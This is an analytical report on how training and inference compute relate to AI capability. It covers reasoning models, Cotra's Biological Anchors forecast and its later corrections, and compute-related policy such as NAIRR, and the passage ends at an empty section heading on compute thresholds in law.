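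On a nine-by-nine board, a program trained with ten times more compute could play just as well with about 15 times less compute per move, until its search had shrunk to a single position. At that rate, a developer who cuts training compute a hundredfold needs about 225 times more compute per move (15²) to get the same level of play. Jones was surprised that the two kinds of compute could replace each other so easily, and suggested that this was because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

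Hex suits this experiment because every finished game has a clear winner. The largest training runs used about 10^17 FLOP, one three-millionth of the compute used to train GPT-3, so the exact rate may not apply to language models. Each network also stopped benefiting from extra search beyond a certain point.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, studied the same exchange in a language model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, using 500 high-school competition math problems. They trained the model to revise its own answers and trained a verifier to judge individual steps. They sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts.

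The best use of extra compute depended on the problem's difficulty. Easy problems gained most from repeated revision, since the first attempt was usually close, while harder ones did better with a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts. Snell and colleagues chose the mixture according to difficulty and matched the accuracy of picking the best of many answers while generating as few as a quarter as many, for example 64 instead of 256. Revision needed a way to select the best version, because without one the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones.

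They then compared this model with one about 14 times larger that answered each question once. To make the comparison fair, they gave both the same total compute. Let *X* be the compute for training the small model and *Y* the compute for running it normally over its lifetime. The large model costs 14*X* + 14*Y*. After paying *X* for its own training, the small model has 13*X* + 14*Y* left, so the compute it can use for each answer rises by a factor of:

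14 + 13 × *X* / *Y*

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and inference about two, so *X* / *Y* is three times the ratio of training tokens to tokens generated in use. Snell and colleagues tested three levels of use:

| Tokens generated in use for each training token | Extra compute per answer for the small model |
|---|---|
| 0.16 | 258× |
| 0.79 | 63× |
| 22 | 16× |

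If developers expect light use, training a small model instead of a large one frees a lot of compute for longer answers. Under heavy use, training is a small part of total compute, so choosing a small model frees little. The results followed this pattern. The small model generally did better on easy and medium problems or under light use, while the large model generally did better on hard problems or under heavy use. Extra inference compute barely helped on the hardest problems.

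The comparison somewhat favored the small model, because the large one got no extra inference compute and Snell and colleagues did not count the 2,048 attempts they used to rate each problem's difficulty as part of the small model's compute. This makes the large model's advantage on hard problems more convincing. Extra attempts help a model that sometimes finds the answer, but they do little to make up for what it has not learned.

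In a more extreme case, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with one billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 mathematics problems, using a method chosen to suit the model and the problem. With the same approach, a seven-billion-parameter model beat far larger reasoning models. The small models needed a separate verifier, and their size does not reflect the compute it used. The approach is also about best suited to mathematics with a single correct answer. But if a 405-fold difference in size can disappear on a popular test, training compute is a poor guide to scores on that test.

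### Training models to reason

OpenAI's o1 made this a practical problem for training compute as a proxy for capability. In *Learning to reason with LLMs*, published on 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced that reinforcement learning had taught the model to use a long chain of thought. One of the tests was AIME, a demanding 15-question American mathematics exam for high-school students.

| Model and method | Score on the 2024 AIME |
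|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% |
| o1, one attempt | 74% |
| o1, most common of 64 answers | 83% |
| o1, best of 1,000 answers according to a learned scorer | 93% |

OpenAI's appendix gives 9% for a single attempt by GPT-4o. The three o1 scores come from the same trained model, so the training compute is the same for each. A chart that places o1 by training compute alone doesn't show whether it solves 74% of the problems or 93%.

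OpenAI also published two graphs in which o1's AIME score rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, one for compute used in reinforcement learning and the other for compute used to answer. The 2018 method counted only training compute, so it could not capture the second trend, in which the score rose without further training.

Programming gave a similar result. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. With 50 submissions per problem, chosen from many candidate programs, it scored 213 points. Choosing the submissions at random would have scored about 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The model could therefore already write good enough programs, but the system could not reliably pick them out when it had only 50 submissions.

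However, the gains varied by task. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, rose only from 88% to between 91% and 92%, and human raters did not prefer the early release, o1-preview, to GPT-4o on some writing tasks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 results*, an outside test, reported only modest scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Therefore, no single multiplier can convert extra inference compute into training compute for every task.

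OpenAI did not publish its training method. DeepSeek described a similar one four months later in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary language model, and gave it no human examples of reasoning. For each question, the model generated 16 answers. A program gave a reward for a correct result and another for the right format, and the procedure compared each answer with the other 15:

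advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 answers are correct, and the reward for format is ignored, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58, so the procedure makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Developers therefore need a steady supply of problems that the model can solve only some of the time.

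DeepSeek ran this for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each, generating about 5.3 million answers in total. Training raised the 2024 AIME score of the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a vote among several answers. The model's reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens during training, although the reward did not include length. When DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens late in training, both length and accuracy jumped.

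This experiment is better evidence about causes than any comparison between companies, because the starting model stayed the same. Reinforcement learning clearly produced the improvement in mathematics, but the experiment does not show how much came from better reasoning and how much from longer reasoning. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), tried to separate the two by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model probably derived from it. When their answers were the same length, the newer model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from reasoning about 30 times longer, which the older model could not do productively.

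### GPT-5's smaller training run

GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although the exact figures are uncertain, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times more training compute than its predecessor, so this was a break with the pattern.

The explanation turns on how developers divide training. *Pre-training* is the long main run on text, and *post-training* is everything that follows, including reinforcement learning. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times more compute on pre-training. According to Epoch AI, reasoning methods then made it possible to reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training:

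- Older method: $200 million for pre-training + $2 million for post-training
- Reasoning method: $20 million for pre-training + $2 million for post-training

These are round numbers for illustration, and the tenfold saving depends on the benchmark. OpenAI did not apply the new method to a model as large as GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time. Reinforcement learning on a larger model needs more compute for every experiment, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, especially Anthropic in programming. This explanation is plausible, but Epoch inferred it from outside the company.

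GPT-4.5 followed the older scaling trend. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a blog post by tmychow, fitted a line to the benchmark scores of eight Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and extended it to GPT-4.5, which the post takes to have used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the line predicted, or slightly better. It disappointed because smaller models had improved through methods that needed less training compute. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude Sonnet 3.6, a smaller model.

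Other leading models also used far less training compute than the largest ones. Epoch AI found that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest known training run of that period, Grok 4's, used about 25 times as much as GPT-4's. Someone who tracked only the record for training compute would have overestimated how much most of the best models needed.

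### Experiments and other hidden compute

A final training run is also a small part of what a laboratory spends on compute. Epoch AI roughly estimated from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training in 2024 and $1.8 billion on inference. The figures came from investor documents that still contained projections for the last quarter, and they probably leave out what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products.

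For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips, a run of 90 to 165 days and a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Taking the geometric mean of each range:

63,000 chips × 122 days × 24 hours × $2.12 ≈ $390 million

That is about 8% of the research and training budget. The final runs for other models raise that share, but Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

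OpenAI seems to have used experiments to make its final training runs more productive without making them larger. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute, including training, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, the year its flagship model's training run shrank. It also estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew roughly fourfold a year over those two years, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million. By then, total capacity, which OpenAI had set aside as a measure in 2018, was a better indicator than training compute of how fast the company was expanding.

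The meaning of "training compute" has become less clear. Distillation hides some of the compute used to produce a model, and Epoch AI had to guess how much compute reinforcement learning added to OpenAI's reasoning models in 2024. It guessed between 1% and 30% of the compute used for the underlying model.

### Did reasoning models speed up progress?

Epoch AI tracks models' overall ability with the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines scores from many benchmarks. It estimates how hard each benchmark is from the overlap in models' results, so success on a hard one counts for more. The scale is arbitrary and has no upper limit. Epoch AI set it so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

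According to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Progress sped up by 40% in October 2024 on a benchmark from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the acceleration "roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models".

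The dates don't fully support that explanation. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, five months after the April break in the index, so either the break's date is imprecise or something other than reasoning models contributed. The date is quite likely imprecise, because only a few models a year set a new record. But developers were also improving their training text and spending much more on experiments in 2024, and the index can't separate these causes.

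Epoch AI also reports that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with six points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. Developers probably moved their best people and data to reasoning models. If so, the comparison exaggerates the effect of reasoning, because the other models improved more slowly partly from neglect.

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested for acceleration more carefully. It fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the measures showed strong evidence of faster progress than a single straight line from 2023 onward would give, and two separate straight lines predicted those three best. Epoch AI concluded that reasoning models seemed to be driving the change. Together with DeepSeek's before-and-after result, this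 makes reasoning the most likely main cause, though its share of the acceleration is still unknown.

### A broken proxy, a better algorithm or a single step?

The same record supports different conclusions about the old measurements. Training compute may no longer be a good proxy for capability. Long reasoning may instead be another algorithmic improvement that, like the Transformer, yields more capability from each unit of training compute. Or the shift to long reasoning may be a single large step that will soon be complete, after which capability will follow training compute again.

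Training compute still has some value as a proxy for capability. GPT-4.5 landed on the line that tmychow fitted to older models, and Snell and colleagues' larger model kept its advantage on hard problems. But training compute alone no longer explains why scores differ between models with different post-training and different amounts of inference compute.

Treating reasoning as an algorithmic gain fits the idea of effective compute better. If reasoning reduces the pre-training compute needed by a factor of ten, an analyst can multiply training compute by ten. But reasoning also uses more compute for each answer, and the adjusted training figure doesn't include it. Hernandez and Brown could safely ignore inference because the image classifiers they measured generally came to need less compute to train without needing more to run.

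A rough calculation shows how large the bill can be. Suppose a developer cuts pre-training tenfold by reducing parameters and text equally, so that the model has about 3.2 times fewer parameters, and makes up for it with answers 30 times longer. Inference then takes about 9.5 times as much compute as before (30 / 3.2). With *X* for the original training compute and *Y* for the original lifetime inference, the change saves compute overall only if:

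0.1*X* + 9.5*Y* < *X* + *Y*, or *Y* < 0.11*X*

The factors of ten and 30 come from different comparisons, so the result is only illustrative. Still, a popular model probably uses far more than a tenth as much compute for inference as for training. For such a model, long reasoning on every question would increase total compute. Long reasoning is worthwhile when customers value the better answers enough, or when the system uses it only for questions that need it.

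### How far can reinforcement learning scale?

Whether the gain is a single step depends on how much further developers can scale reinforcement learning. Ord argues that the gains that take little compute are nearly over. From OpenAI's two o1 graphs, he estimated that a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, but a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope was about half the first, so a rise from 20% to 80% would take twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

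OpenAI's graph for its next reasoning model, o3, supports this estimate. Over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning across o1 and o3, the score rose from about 26% to 88%. Ord also found that o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, as his rule predicts for a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3, but this is weaker support because Ord had to assume that GPT-5 received another tenfold increase.

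Poor returns did not matter much at first because reinforcement learning initially used very little compute. The table begins with a model that uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total training compute, relative to pre-training | Increase in the total for the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
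| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1× |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

By Ord's rule, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute brings roughly the same benefit, but the early increases barely change total training compute, while the later ones multiply it by almost ten. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning already used as much compute as pre-training. If so, and if Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 covers both, about half of the compute that put Grok 4 back on the long-run trend went to reinforcement learning, which used very little compute in earlier language models. Models with the same total training compute can therefore differ in how much of it went to each kind of training.

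Ord claims that a gain as large as the step from one GPT generation to the next would require a million times more reinforcement learning. He treats 100 times more pre-training as equivalent to 1,000 times more inference, citing Jones among others, and squares the inference figure to convert it into reinforcement learning. But Jones's own exchange rate gives 225 instead of 1,000, which lowers the result to about 50,000. Starting from Grok 4, total training compute would still have to grow about 25,000-fold. At the recent fivefold yearly growth, that would take over six years, compared with less than three for a hundredfold increase in pre-training. Ord's conclusion therefore still holds, though Jones's results come from a board game, which is weak evidence for either number.

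Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, accepts that many gains from reinforcement learning depend on longer outputs, and that extra inference often seems more efficient for tasks a model can already solve. It doubts the factor of 10,000 because the slopes come from a few points on graphs whose original versions had no numbers on the horizontal axis, and because OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was so cheap.

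The return on reinforcement learning compute also depends on the algorithm. Epoch AI cites a study of scaling laws for reinforcement learning in which a newer method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method DeepSeek used. Doubling the slope in Ord's comparison would make 100 times more reinforcement learning worth as much as 100 times more inference. The study used much less compute than o1 or o3, so it can't show that this has happened, but it does show that Ord's factor describes the methods of 2024 and early 2025, and that better methods could change it as they changed the value of pre-training compute.

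Epoch AI cited an estimate that compute for reinforcement learning could grow tenfold every four months, but thought this pace could not last much more than a year. It expected developers to return to larger training runs, and GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. It has not published a compute estimate for a later OpenAI flagship that could show whether this happened. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post from 2026, reports that the length of task models could complete was growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It also predicts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute.

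The capabilities index does not yet show that slowdown. Scores jumped six points at the start of the reasoning era, from o1-mini in September 2024 to the full o1 in December, partly because o1-mini was a small model. The best score then rose another 11 points in the 11 months to Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, still well above the earlier eight points a year. A year later, Epoch AI still put the trend since the first reasoning models at 14 points a year. Scores would have risen more slowly if there had been a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. However, a line fitted to two years of data could hide a recent slowdown, and developers publish too little about reinforcement learning to show what has kept the pace up.

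### Does the cost of long answers last?

Ord is also concerned about who pays. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user, but long reasoning costs money for every answer. If an ability needs 30 times more inference, having more customers does not make each answer cheaper.

Epoch AI replies that the cost of a given ability falls quickly, because developers train smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones, newer models reach the answer in fewer tokens, and chips improve. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. But each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold per year.

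Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of five to ten each year. At that rate, a 30-fold increase in cost would be offset in about a year and a half to two years. The estimate may be too optimistic for ordinary work, because small models trained on the answers of large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks. There may also be a size below which a model can't handle varied tasks.

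The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Ord is concerned with what the newest abilities cost, while Epoch AI tracks how the price of a given ability changes. Epoch AI imagines a complex piece of software that an AI system can first reproduce for $50,000. Two years later, the same job would cost between $500 and $2,000, but the hardest job AI can do by then may again cost $50,000.

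## What happened to forecasts that relied on these measurements?

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors*, probably the most influential forecast to use these measurements, gave a median date of about 2050 for AI that transforms the world. Cotra started from the finding that the compute needed to train an image classifier to a given performance halved every 16 months, and she assumed that progress towards such AI would be even slower. Most later estimates for language models show much faster progress. Her slow rate explains most of the gap between the effective compute she projected and the higher actual level. It explains less of the change in forecast dates than a prominent retrospective claims.

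### How the forecast works

Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know when someone could train *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. According to Epoch AI's visual guide to her report, she treated compute as the key bottleneck because it is a concrete quantity. The calculation has four steps:

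1. Estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020.
2. Project how quickly better algorithms will lower that requirement.
3. Project how much compute the largest project could buy, given its budget and the price of hardware.
4. Find the year when the available compute reaches the requirement.

The first step is the most speculative. Cotra based it on several biological comparisons, which she called anchors. Some started from the computing capacity of a human brain and varied how far ahead the AI had to plan, from seconds to years. The anchor that required the most computation counted all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. Different accounts of the report give totals from 10^41 to 10^45 FLOP for this anchor. She weighted the anchors by plausibility and combined them into one probability distribution.

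If every growth rate stays constant, the last step is a short calculation. Let *A* be the compute available in 2020, *R* the requirement with 2020 algorithms and *g* the yearly growth in effective compute. The two lines meet after *t* years:

*A* × *g*^*t* = *R*, so *t* = log(*R* / *A*) / log(*g*)

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander puts the gap between *A* and *R* at about twelve orders of magnitude. He says Cotra expected growth of 3.6 times a year, which would close the gap in 22 years, by 2042. Her actual median was later. Alexander's earlier essay, *Biological Anchors*, gives her results as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The dates differ partly because Cotra left some probability for the case in which no amount of compute would be enough. The formula therefore doesn't reproduce her date, though it is useful for comparing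 growth rates.

### How 16 months became 32

For algorithmic progress, Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain at AlexNet's accuracy. She knew of only one other systematic study, Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), which predated most of the deep-learning boom and mostly covered other kinds of software. She didn't examine it in detail, but her colleague Paul Christiano, who knew the results, thought they were consistent with halving times of 13 to 36 months.

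She then lengthened the halving time for two reasons. First, both studies covered narrow problems with clear tests, which many researchers could work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so researchers couldn't measure their progress towards one, and improvements would have to carry over from other tasks. Second, such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and movement, and halving its total compute could require progress on all of them.

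Alexander puts the rate she ended up with at about 30% a year, or a halving every 32 months, which is twice the measured halving time.

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main component of the model. She expected many readers to change the number, and some to prefer a faster rate.

Cotra's reasons were sensible, but the paper she relied on also contained evidence for a faster rate, including the six-month halving time in translation. Her point about direct measurement mattered less than she thought, because developers of language models could optimise the loss directly, and lowering it improved a wide range of abilities.

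Alexander blames the choice of task, because AlexNet's accuracy was an easy target by 2019. Scale also matters. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that multi-query attention, a 2019 memory-saving technique, did little for small models but became important in much larger ones.

At least one early critic, the blogger nostalgebraist, noticed that Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image classifiers, though his main objection was that her overall forecast depended on Moore's law continuing. He praised her for saying where she had spent her time but complained that she had focused on the wrong things.

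### Two different figures of 3.6

In 2023, Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to account for AI systems speeding up AI research. His report, published by Open Philanthropy, estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another essay by Alexander, gives his estimate as about three years. Including this feedback moved the median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can, from 2053 to 2043.

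In 2025, John Crox checked Davidson's assumptions against Epoch AI's newer data. Alexander applied the comparison to Cotra as well:

| Yearly growth | Expected by Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | About 2.8× (implied) | 3.6× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Cotra and Davidson expected a growth figure of 3.6 from hardware and algorithms together. Epoch AI's data show the same figure for hardware alone, so effective compute would have grown as fast as Cotra and Davidson expected even if algorithms had not improved after 2020.

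The forecasts came close on spending and on the price of compute, which Alexander rightly calls impressive. Their projection of physical compute was too low by a factor of only about 1.3 a year. It left out the growing length of training runs, which could by itself explain most of the gap.

Over five years, the difference in effective compute becomes very large:

- Expected: 3.6^5 ≈ 600-fold
- Epoch AI's figures: 10.7^5 ≈ 140,000-fold
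- Ratio: about 230

Algorithms account for a factor of about 65 in the shortfall, or (3.0 / 1.3)^5, and physical compute accounts for the remaining factor of 3.5. Keeping the 16-month halving time would have left an 18-fold algorithmic shortfall after five years, and Cotra's decision to lengthen the halving time made that shortfall nearly four times larger. Most of the algorithmic error therefore came from applying a measurement of image classifiers to a different kind of system, and a smaller part came from her adjustment.

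The ratio of 230 is imprecise. Crox put the growth in Davidson's interactive model at about 2.5 times a year and the observed growth at about 12 times, which would make the ratio roughly 2,500. The observed growth in physical compute, 3.6 times a year, is also lower than the four to five times a year that Epoch AI finds when it measures the largest training runs directly.

### Does faster growth explain the missed date?

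According to Alexander, putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model moves its estimate for AGI to 2030. He concludes that correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current expectations.

Crox's calculation doesn't support that conclusion, because he changed more than the growth rates in the model. He also lowered the effective compute needed to automate the whole economy from Davidson's 10^36 FLOP to about 2 × 10^32. To get this figure, he assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research and development, then used the size of those systems and Davidson's estimate of how much more compute full automation would take.

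| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full economic automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | Late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox's overall average of 2030 came from several scenarios, some of which assumed growth would slow. The new growth rates account for only about half the shift. The other half depends on the 2.5% figure, which Crox admitted was hard to ground in data. He considered values from 1% to 10% plausible.

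His second change also suggests that the biological part of the forecast may have been further off than the growth rates, since the requirement fell 5,000-fold, more than the 230-fold gap in effective compute after five years. Alexander, by contrast, thinks the anchors held up well. He reports that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain planning hours or days ahead, hardly changes the result. That suggests that the average is stable, but it doesn't show that the brain was a good guide to the compute required.

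Researchers also disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress, and Anson Ho doubts his team's 2.8-fold estimate. The table combines different rates with observed physical growth of 3.6 times a year.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Basis | Effective compute per year | Ratio to Cotra's projection after five years | Years to close a gap of twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | Ho and colleagues' rate, nine times slower | 4.0× | 1.8 | 20 |
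| 1.3× | Cotra's assumption | 4.7× | 3.7 | 18 |
| 1.7× | 16-month halving | 6.1× | 13 | 15 |
| 3.0× | Epoch AI's figure | 10.7× | 230 | 12 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 36× | 100,000 | 8 |

Cotra probably underestimated algorithmic progress, because most estimates for language models are well above the rate she assumed. The size of her error is very uncertain, though. If the slowest estimate is right, the rate she assumed was slightly too fast, and her projection of effective compute was off by less than a factor of two.

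The date can't be tested yet, because nobody has built AGI. Alexander judges the corrected forecast by current opinion, saying that 2030 "matches the current vibes". That opinion partly reflects the same growth figures, so the match is weak confirmation. If AGI arrives in the 2040s, Cotra's original date will look better than the corrected one.

### Single numbers where there should have been ranges

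Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research argued in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* that Cotra's 2020 report gave too little weight to early dates. He had two more years of data than Cotra and correctly guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. In a passage that Alexander quotes, he also called the model overconfident because it used fixed values for the price of compute and for algorithmic efficiency instead of "distributions that change over time".

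Errors in growth rates matter more than errors in the other inputs because they compound every year. If compute grows 3.6 times a year, underestimating the compute requirement tenfold makes the forecast less than two years too early. Changing algorithmic progress from 1.3 to 3.0 times a year, with physical compute growing as Cotra expected, shortens the wait from 22 years to 13.

Cotra could have built a reasonable range from evidence she already had. The slow end of Christiano's range was a halving every 36 months, and Hernandez and Brown's translation result was a halving every six months. The simple formula gives 2042 for the slower rate and 2031 for the faster one. This range is wide, and its fast end is slightly faster than Epoch AI's threefold figure. Cotra's single adjusted value hid that uncertainty, although she described it in words and let readers change the inputs. According to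 Alexander, her published distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

### Was the whole method wrong?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, thought that better inputs wouldn't have helped. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, he argued that evolution, brains and AI developers use computation so differently that the amount one needs is no useful guide to the amount another needs. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He also suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, so the first AGI would need methods that Cotra's parameters might not cover.

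Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the forecast gives a *soft upper bound* on the date of AGI and doesn't require AGI to come from the methods of 2020. If a brute-force method will be affordable by a certain year, he reasoned, someone will probably have built AGI by then, using either that method or a cheaper one. He makes the same case in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

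This is a good defence of the method, but an upper bound of 2052 is consistent with AGI in 2030 and would have been of little use to anyone preparing for that date. Cotra herself treated her results as a rough central estimate. She noted that the model predicts when enough compute becomes affordable. She thought it would give too high a probability for years as early as 2025, because data or testing might hold developers back, and too low a probability for 2075, because someone would probably have found another route by then.

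So far, Yudkowsky's doubt about GPT looks mistaken, since GPT-4.5 scored about as well as the trend from smaller models predicted. But he was probably right that Cotra's dates were too late. Alexander credits him for reasoning that either deep learning would succeed sooner or researchers would invent something better before the 2050s.

One critic replied to Alexander that Yudkowsky deserved more credit. The critic argued that reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, since they account for much of the recent progress and Cotra's model did not include them. Alexander considers them too small a change to count as a new paradigm. Reasoning models use the same kind of network as earlier models and build on the same pre-training, which supports Alexander, but they weakened the link between training compute and ability that the forecast depends on.

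The same critic objected to averaging the anchors. Multiplying several rough guesses often works because some are too high and others too low. If each of five guesses is off by about a factor of two, the result is typically off by less than a factor of five. But this method only works if every guess has some connection to the truth, and the critic doubted that the evolution anchor did, because microscopic worms account for over 90% of its computation. Karnofsky's answer to Yudkowsky applies here too. People can probably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did, so the anchor has some value as an upper limit but is a poor choice for an average.

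Cotra has since based forecasts on more direct measurements. In January 2026, she predicted that year's AI progress in software engineering, partly from METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. These forecasts did not require her to convert compute into ability or extrapolate over decades. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that they already felt "much too conservative".

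## How well did the measurements serve policymakers?

The measurements gave policymakers a convenient unit to write into law but were a poor guide to where to set the threshold. The US government built a shared computing programme for academics, as OpenAI had urged, but it is only plausible that OpenAI's figures influenced the decision. The measurements' influence on compute thresholds is better documented. The European Commission tells developers to estimate training compute with a rule that it credits to Kaplan and colleagues. But DeepSeek's R1, a leading reasoning model, fell below the EU's compute threshold for the most capable models months before the duties attached to that threshold began to apply.

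### Public computing for universities

OpenAI's advice to governments became more specific over time. In 2019 it suggested they consider increasing funding for academic research. In May 2020 it asked specifically for compute, so that academics could "replicate, reproduce, and extend industry research".

A month later, the founding co-chairs of the Senate AI Caucus introduced a bill to create a task force on a national research cloud that would give academics computing power and data. VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) reported that more than 20 organisations supported the idea, including Google, IBM, Nvidia, Stanford University and Amazon's cloud business.

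OpenAI's numbers may have helped, but the idea of a task force also had other sources. Stanford HAI's *National AI Research Resource* called for the same kind of task force and described it as possibly one of the government's most strategic research investments ever. Universities could see without a doubling time that they couldn't afford the hardware, and several of the bill's supporters sold cloud computing or chips, so they had a commercial interest in it.

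The task force recommended a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in 2023, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it in January 2024. According to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*, the pilot kept running after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. It was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is now making it a permanent part of its research infrastructure, GovExec (2026) reports. Congress has still not written it into law, though senators reintroduced a bill to do so in 2026.

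According to Bruch's *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (2026), the pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources by September 2026. That month NSF announced $35 million over five years for the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run an operations centre for the programme. The money pays for coordination, a web portal, training and user support. Federal, academic and private providers supply the computing.

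Academics got access to more compute, but not on the scale that OpenAI's argument implied. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million, 14 times the whole five-year award. A researcher with a NAIRR allocation can study existing models and train small ones, but can't replicate a frontier training run. The programme also depends partly on donations from the industry whose work academics were supposed to check, and OpenAI is one of its partners.

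### Talent before compute

In a January 2022 report, CSET argued that the 3.4-month trend was unaffordable. It advised that if progress was going to depend more on algorithms and hardware design, governments should attract and train talented researchers "rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power". CSET suggested that NAIRR should also teach researchers to work with modern algorithms and manage AI infrastructure. It wanted support for researchers with small and moderate budgets because it feared that a few rich laboratories would dominate the field.

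NAIRR's operations centre and a newer NSF programme both closely resemble what CSET recommended. Under the newer programme, NSF plans to spend $100 million on up to ten regional AI hubs. Its money will go to coordination, workforce development and training for university staff, while partners in each region are to pool the resources for the computers. But neither Bruch's announcement nor NSF's statement on the operations centre mentions CSET, and Stanford had already asked for "the necessary expertise" alongside the machines in its appeal, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that CSET had an influence.

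The advice was better supported for ordinary researchers than for frontier developers. Its premise failed at the frontier, where compute kept growing by a factor of four to five each year and the companies that spent the most on it built most of the leading models. For ordinary researchers, CSET had separate and better evidence. It surveyed more than 400 of them and concluded from this and related research that talent was probably a bigger constraint than compute for most.

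Later evidence supports CSET's worry about concentration. Epoch AI estimates that two companies used 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

### Compute thresholds in law

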